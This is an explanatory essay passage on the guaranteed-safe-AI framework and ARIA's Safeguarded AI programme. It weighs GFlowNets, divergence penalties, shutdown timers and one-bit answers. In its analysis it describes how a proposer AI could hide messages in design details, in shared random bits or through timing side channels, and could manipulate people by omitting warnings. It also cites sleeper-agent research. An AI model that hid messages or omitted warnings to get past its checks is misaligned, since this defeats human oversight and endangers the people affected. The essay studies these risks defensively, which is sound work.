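Responding to the online announcement of the framework's paper, one reader asked how a specification could permit good influences on people's minds, such as a radical change of ideas, but not bad ones, such as an AI driving someone insane. A proponent of the approach answered that very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance. On this view, people might use such a system to design a better solar farm, but not to chat.

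The proponent conceded that a malicious system could still hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of designs that it proved safe. The free vent settings in the greenhouse are details of this kind. The proponent suggested training the system with a GFlowNet objective, which was supposed to discourage it from making designs needlessly complex or favoring some designs over equally complex ones. The proponent expected this to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and hoped to fund an experiment by the end of 2025. The experiment would have resembled the "sleeper agents" research, in which researchers train a model to misbehave and then test whether safety training removes the behavior.

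The critic replied that hidden messages are only one way a system can cause harm through a design, and that it can also manipulate people by leaving information out. Penalties on complexity would probably remove helpful features along with harmful ones. The critic also doubted that a system could help in ways its designers hadn't considered and still be unable to cause harm. An experiment that found no problem would show only that nobody had found one yet, which is not enough to call a system "guaranteed safe."

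### Sampling in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, is a neural network that builds an object step by step. Training aims to make it produce each finished object x with probability

P(x) = R(x) / (sum of R over all objects)

where R is the reward. An ordinary reward maximizer would always produce the object with the highest reward. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest GFlowNets for a different purpose, which is to sample plausible world models in proportion to their probability given the data.

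The "flow" resembles water running through branching pipes. Suppose the reward in the greenhouse is the formal score, and actions that fail the check get zero. The network first chooses between a plan for the vents and a plan for the village's water. The three vent plans (leave them, open one, open all the roof vents) have rewards of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.80, so 1.85 units flow down that branch. The other branch gets 0.90. The network takes the vent branch with probability 1.85/2.75, or 67%, and then opens all the roof vents with probability 0.80/1.85, or 43%. The overall probability of opening all the roof vents is therefore 29%, which equals that plan's share of the total reward (0.80/2.75).

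| Accepted action | Reward | Chance with a perfect GFlowNet | Chance with a maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vents | 0.50 | 18% | 0% |
| Open one vent | 0.55 | 20% | 0% |
| Open all the roof vents | 0.80 | 29% | 0% |
| Divert the village's water | 0.90 | 33% | 100% |

A perfect GFlowNet is much safer than the maximizer here, but it still takes the village's water a third of the time. The reward doesn't include the village, so sampling in proportion to it can't protect the village. The reward plays the role of a quantilizer's base distribution, so safety depends on how the reward is chosen.

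A GFlowNet is better suited to the hidden-message problem. If a trillion vent settings all earn the same reward, a perfect GFlowNet picks each with equal probability, so the setting can't carry a message. The penalty on complexity contributes less to this than the random sampling does. Suppose the reward for an accepted design is 2^(−L), where L is the length of its description in bits. Adding a particular 20-bit message makes a design about a million times less likely. But there are about a million possible 20-bit messages, so designs with some 20-bit addition are together as likely as the plain design. The addition can't communicate anything because the sampler picks it at random.

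The penalty can even encourage manipulation by omission. Suppose two plans for the misting system both satisfy the specification and differ only in that one includes a 200-bit warning that someone has to close a valve before the next heat wave. The plan without the warning is 2²⁰⁰ times as likely. The penalty would also discourage including a spare pump or an explanation of how to repair the system, as the critic feared.

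Whether GFlowNets give a guarantee depends on how closely the trained network matches the formula. Training checks only a sample of the objects the network might build, so a network can fit that sample well but choose differently in a rare situation. Dalrymple's thesis cites the sleeper-agents research as evidence that current methods for making existing models safer can't be relied on, and the same doubt would apply to training with a GFlowNet objective.

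Examining the outputs may not reveal whether they carry a hidden message either. Suppose the proposer and an accomplice share a secret list of random bits. The proposer flips each bit of its 40-bit message where the corresponding bit in the list is 1, and uses the result as the vent setting. To everyone else, every setting is as likely as under fair sampling, so no statistical test of the settings can find the message.

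Developers can block this trick by reading the network's probabilities and supplying the random numbers themselves. They would then need to show that the probabilities are correct in every situation. A proof of that, together with a public record of the draw, could provide a guarantee against hidden messages that the training objective alone doesn't.

### The price of unnecessary facts

The critic raised a second objection in the same discussion. If designers are unsure which specification is right, they may require the AI to act conservatively under many of them. The critic expected such an AI either to do nothing (paralysis) or to hold the world on whatever path is least harmful under the specifications (lock-in). For example, a grid controller might refuse every new connection because each one adds some risk.

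Requiring an action to satisfy many specifications could cause paralysis. If there are 20 specifications, and each independently accepts half of the useful actions, only about one useful action in a million satisfies them all. In practice the specifications would overlap, so the share would be higher, but adding a specification can shrink the accepted set but never enlarge it.

The proponent agreed that doing nothing was the most likely failure, but thought designers could specify some valuable tasks in ways that avoided it. The proponent's example was a robot that installs solar panels without hurting animals or permanently changing existing buildings, and that speaks to people only from a structured script.

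For lock-in, the proponent suggested an objective called the free energy of the expected future. The name comes from active inference, a theory of perception and action. The objective compares two distributions over outcomes. P contains the outcomes that follow if the AI carries out its policy. Q contains the outcomes that one would see by taking the world without that intervention and keeping only the cases in which the goal happens to be met. The AI pays a penalty equal to the divergence between them:

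D = Σ P(x) × log2(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes x. If the policy achieves the goal and leaves everything else as it usually is when the goal is met, P equals Q and the penalty is zero. If the policy also fixes facts that the goal doesn't require, the penalty rises.

Suppose ten people in the village each flip a fair coin, and the flips have nothing to do with the seedlings. When the seedlings survive, each of the 1,024 possible sequences has probability 1/1,024. A policy that forces all ten coins to land heads gives that sequence probability 1, so the penalty is log2(1 / (1/1,024)) = log2(1,024) = 10 bits, one for each coin.

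This penalty would discourage lock-in, since a world held on one path has many fixed facts. It could also discourage hidden messages. A policy that fixes one vent setting out of 2⁴⁰ equally likely ones incurs a 40-bit penalty, which it can avoid by leaving the setting to chance.

But the penalty measures how unusual a fact is, which can be very different from how harmful it is. For example, 0.4% of the gardeners' actions that score at least 0.80 divert the village's water. The table gives the penalty for making that fact certain, and for doing the same with each of three others.

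| Fact that the policy makes certain | Its usual chance when the goal is met | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ten coins all land heads | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| The village loses its water | 0.4% | 8 bits |
| The seedlings become resistant to a common mold | 1 in a million | 20 bits |
| The hospital keeps its power | 99.9% | 0.001 bits |

The policy's penalty is smaller for taking the village's water than for rigging ten harmless coins, and it is largest for the resistant seedlings, which everyone would welcome. The critic objected to the proposal on these grounds. People want many facts beyond the specification to be likely, because it doesn't mention everything they care about.

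Proving a limit on the divergence would also give limited protection against rare catastrophes, because the divergence is an average and can stay small even when a rare event becomes much more likely. Suppose a catastrophe has a chance of one in a million under Q, and a proof limits the divergence to one bit. The policy can still cause the catastrophe about 6.8% of the time. Those cases contribute 0.068 × log2(68,000), or about 1.09 bits, and the remaining cases reduce the total by about 0.09. A quantilizer that samples from the top half of a base distribution also applies one bit of optimization pressure, but it can at most double the chance of the catastrophe, to two in a million, because its bound applies to every event separately.

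### A timer on the utility function

The proponent's other protection against lock-in was a time-bounded utility function, which ignores everything after a deadline. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explains that the idea was part of Dalrymple's earlier plan, in which the reward turns negative if an agent hasn't shut down gracefully by the deadline. A high-level policy might run for a week and the narrow agents under it for a minute each. This gives the designers a "shutdown timer", but not a button they can press at any moment.

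An agent whose utility counts only what happens through Friday has no reason to resist being replaced on Saturday, and people can correct the specification between runs. But the agent also has no reason to care about later outcomes, and the critic asked whether this means the guarantee doesn't cover them. If the greenhouse agent's deadline is Friday night, it values a pump repair that fails on Saturday morning as much as one that lasts for years.

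Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a related safeguard for whole systems. The designers deploy a policy for a limited time, and if they can't verify it again by the end, the system moves to a safe mode. They warn that switching off isn't always safe, for example when the system is controlling a moving car. Designers could therefore require proof that the backup policy can handle the final state. That would rule out the bad pump repair if the world model includes pump wear, but the proposer could still leave the backup policy with any problem that the model omits.

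### One bit per answer

Ammann answers the hidden-message objection more directly by proposing the single-correct-answer approach, which requires a proof that the solution is both correct and unique. The AI can then only answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit. Neither training objective provides this limit.

One bit per answer adds up to about 13 kilobytes a year for a grid controller that acts every five minutes. A reader of Ammann's reply noted that the AI might also send information through how long it takes or how much energy it uses. The reader suggested limiting the total bits people receive from the AI, with separate limits per minute and per year, but said that nobody knows what limits would be safe.

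Another reader asked what share of economically valuable work allows proofs of both correctness and uniqueness. Ammann gives no estimate. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, she suggests putting an upper bound on the entropy (unpredictability) of the AI's choice.

Ammann's limit would leave as little as possible open, whereas the two training objectives make irrelevant details as random as possible so that the AI has no control over them. Designers could combine the two approaches by having a public random number settle the details. The details would then vary between runs, but anyone who knew the number could predict them exactly, so the AI would convey nothing through them.

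None of these measures improves the specification. An AI that always diverts the water makes a perfectly predictable choice with an entropy of zero.

### Whether adequate specifications exist

The guarantee is useful only if people can write specifications that exclude the harms they care about. Kolly and Segerie call the optimistic view the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that designers can find a list of requirements that keeps an AI from doing anything unacceptable, without describing everything people value. In Dalrymple's example, you can protect someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you don't understand music.

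A limit on loudness is a good example of a specification that works, because loudness causes the damage and an instrument can measure it. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding requirements that would keep an AI safe for a few weeks, until people found a better solution. Kolly and Segerie thought relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. The critic in the online discussion went further, expecting an adequate safety specification to be about as hard to find as a full specification of human values.

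Ammann's reply accepts part of this criticism. She doesn't think guaranteed safe AI is promising for chatbots, since natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for areas with solid scientific knowledge and no chaotic behavior, such as electrical grids and supply chains. There, the specification can list states that the system must avoid and leave out the rest of human values. She argues that many narrow applications could together add up to broad coverage.

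Ammann's hardest example is deciding whether a virus could infect people. A critic, Andrew Dickson, had argued that nobody should expect provably safe machines for making DNA. Ammann answers that designers can check a virus without simulating a whole human body. They can examine how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of a human cell, to see whether any could help the virus enter. If none could, she argues, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells too.

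If the models of the proteins are correct, this test errs on the side of caution for the harm it covers. But a virus that infected only wheat would pass, and it could still cause a famine. If the designers noticed this, they could add tests for crops, livestock, and so on, but they would again depend on having thought of everything that matters.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, recommended a simpler rule for DNA machines. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machines would make nothing else. The proof would only have to show that nobody can get around the list. This rule would greatly reduce the proposer's freedom, but an AI's new discoveries would have to wait for the board's approval.

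A critic who had declined an offer to co-author the framework argued that its advocates are inconsistent, because they restrict it to closed, well-understood areas when discussing its feasibility but appeal to the dangers of general AI when arguing for its importance. The critic called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this unfair because the framework had been published less than a year earlier and several funded projects had only just begun.

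A narrow specification can be good enough, as the sound limit shows. Ammann also claims only that the approach deserves serious investment. But the easier a task is to specify, the less designers need a proposer that finds actions they couldn't have imagined. A working system in one difficult area, with a specification that outsiders had tried hard to exploit, would be much better evidence than further argument.

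### From gatekeeper to toolkit

Safeguarded AI was supposed to produce such a demonstration. Its funder, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally planned to pay for a secure laboratory that would adapt frontier models to build world models, find proofs and train controllers. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade leading AI developers to agree to use the most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. He thought such an agreement could be in everyone's interest if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted ones in the meantime.

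In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for that laboratory shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. He also thought the selection would probably end without a winner.

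By May 2026, Ammann had become programme director. *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0* (Ammann, 2026) redirects the £18 million set aside for adapting models. The money will instead fund software tools that any AI system can use to write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in May 2026 it still had unallocated money for applications.

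The programme seems to have dropped the hidden-message experiment, which neither the interview nor the new thesis mentions. Someone may have run it, but the programme has cancelled the branch that would have studied how to train a proposer. It now expects to use proposers trained by other organizations, so it has less control over what they optimize and has to rely more on the criterion.

Ammann similarly concludes that as AI systems take over more of the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people need to audit these carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools to find hidden assumptions and cases where a system meets its specification but people would object. It is also funding research on how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable.

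Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because designers can define many software failures exactly. An earlier American programme, HACMS, built formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

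Even a firewall's specification leaves some choices to the AI that writes the program. If it requires only that no unauthorized message get through, a firewall that blocks everything satisfies it. If authorized messages must also arrive within 50 milliseconds, the program can still vary the delays within that limit, and someone watching the traffic could read a signal in them. Designers who foresee this could require the same delay for every message, which is far easier to state and check than a rule about a village or a wheat harvest.

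ARIA plans to release the tools openly, so that AI companies can also use them to train their next models. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple says that a proof checker will be harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A proof does have to cover every case, but if the specification is wrong, training will reward a model for satisfying the wrong specification.

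In the new thesis, the proposer's character still matters even with checking. Ammann writes that the programme's approach shouldn't require anyone to trust AI systems blindly, but that its benefits still depend on how aligned and reliable those systems are. She leaves open whether people should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
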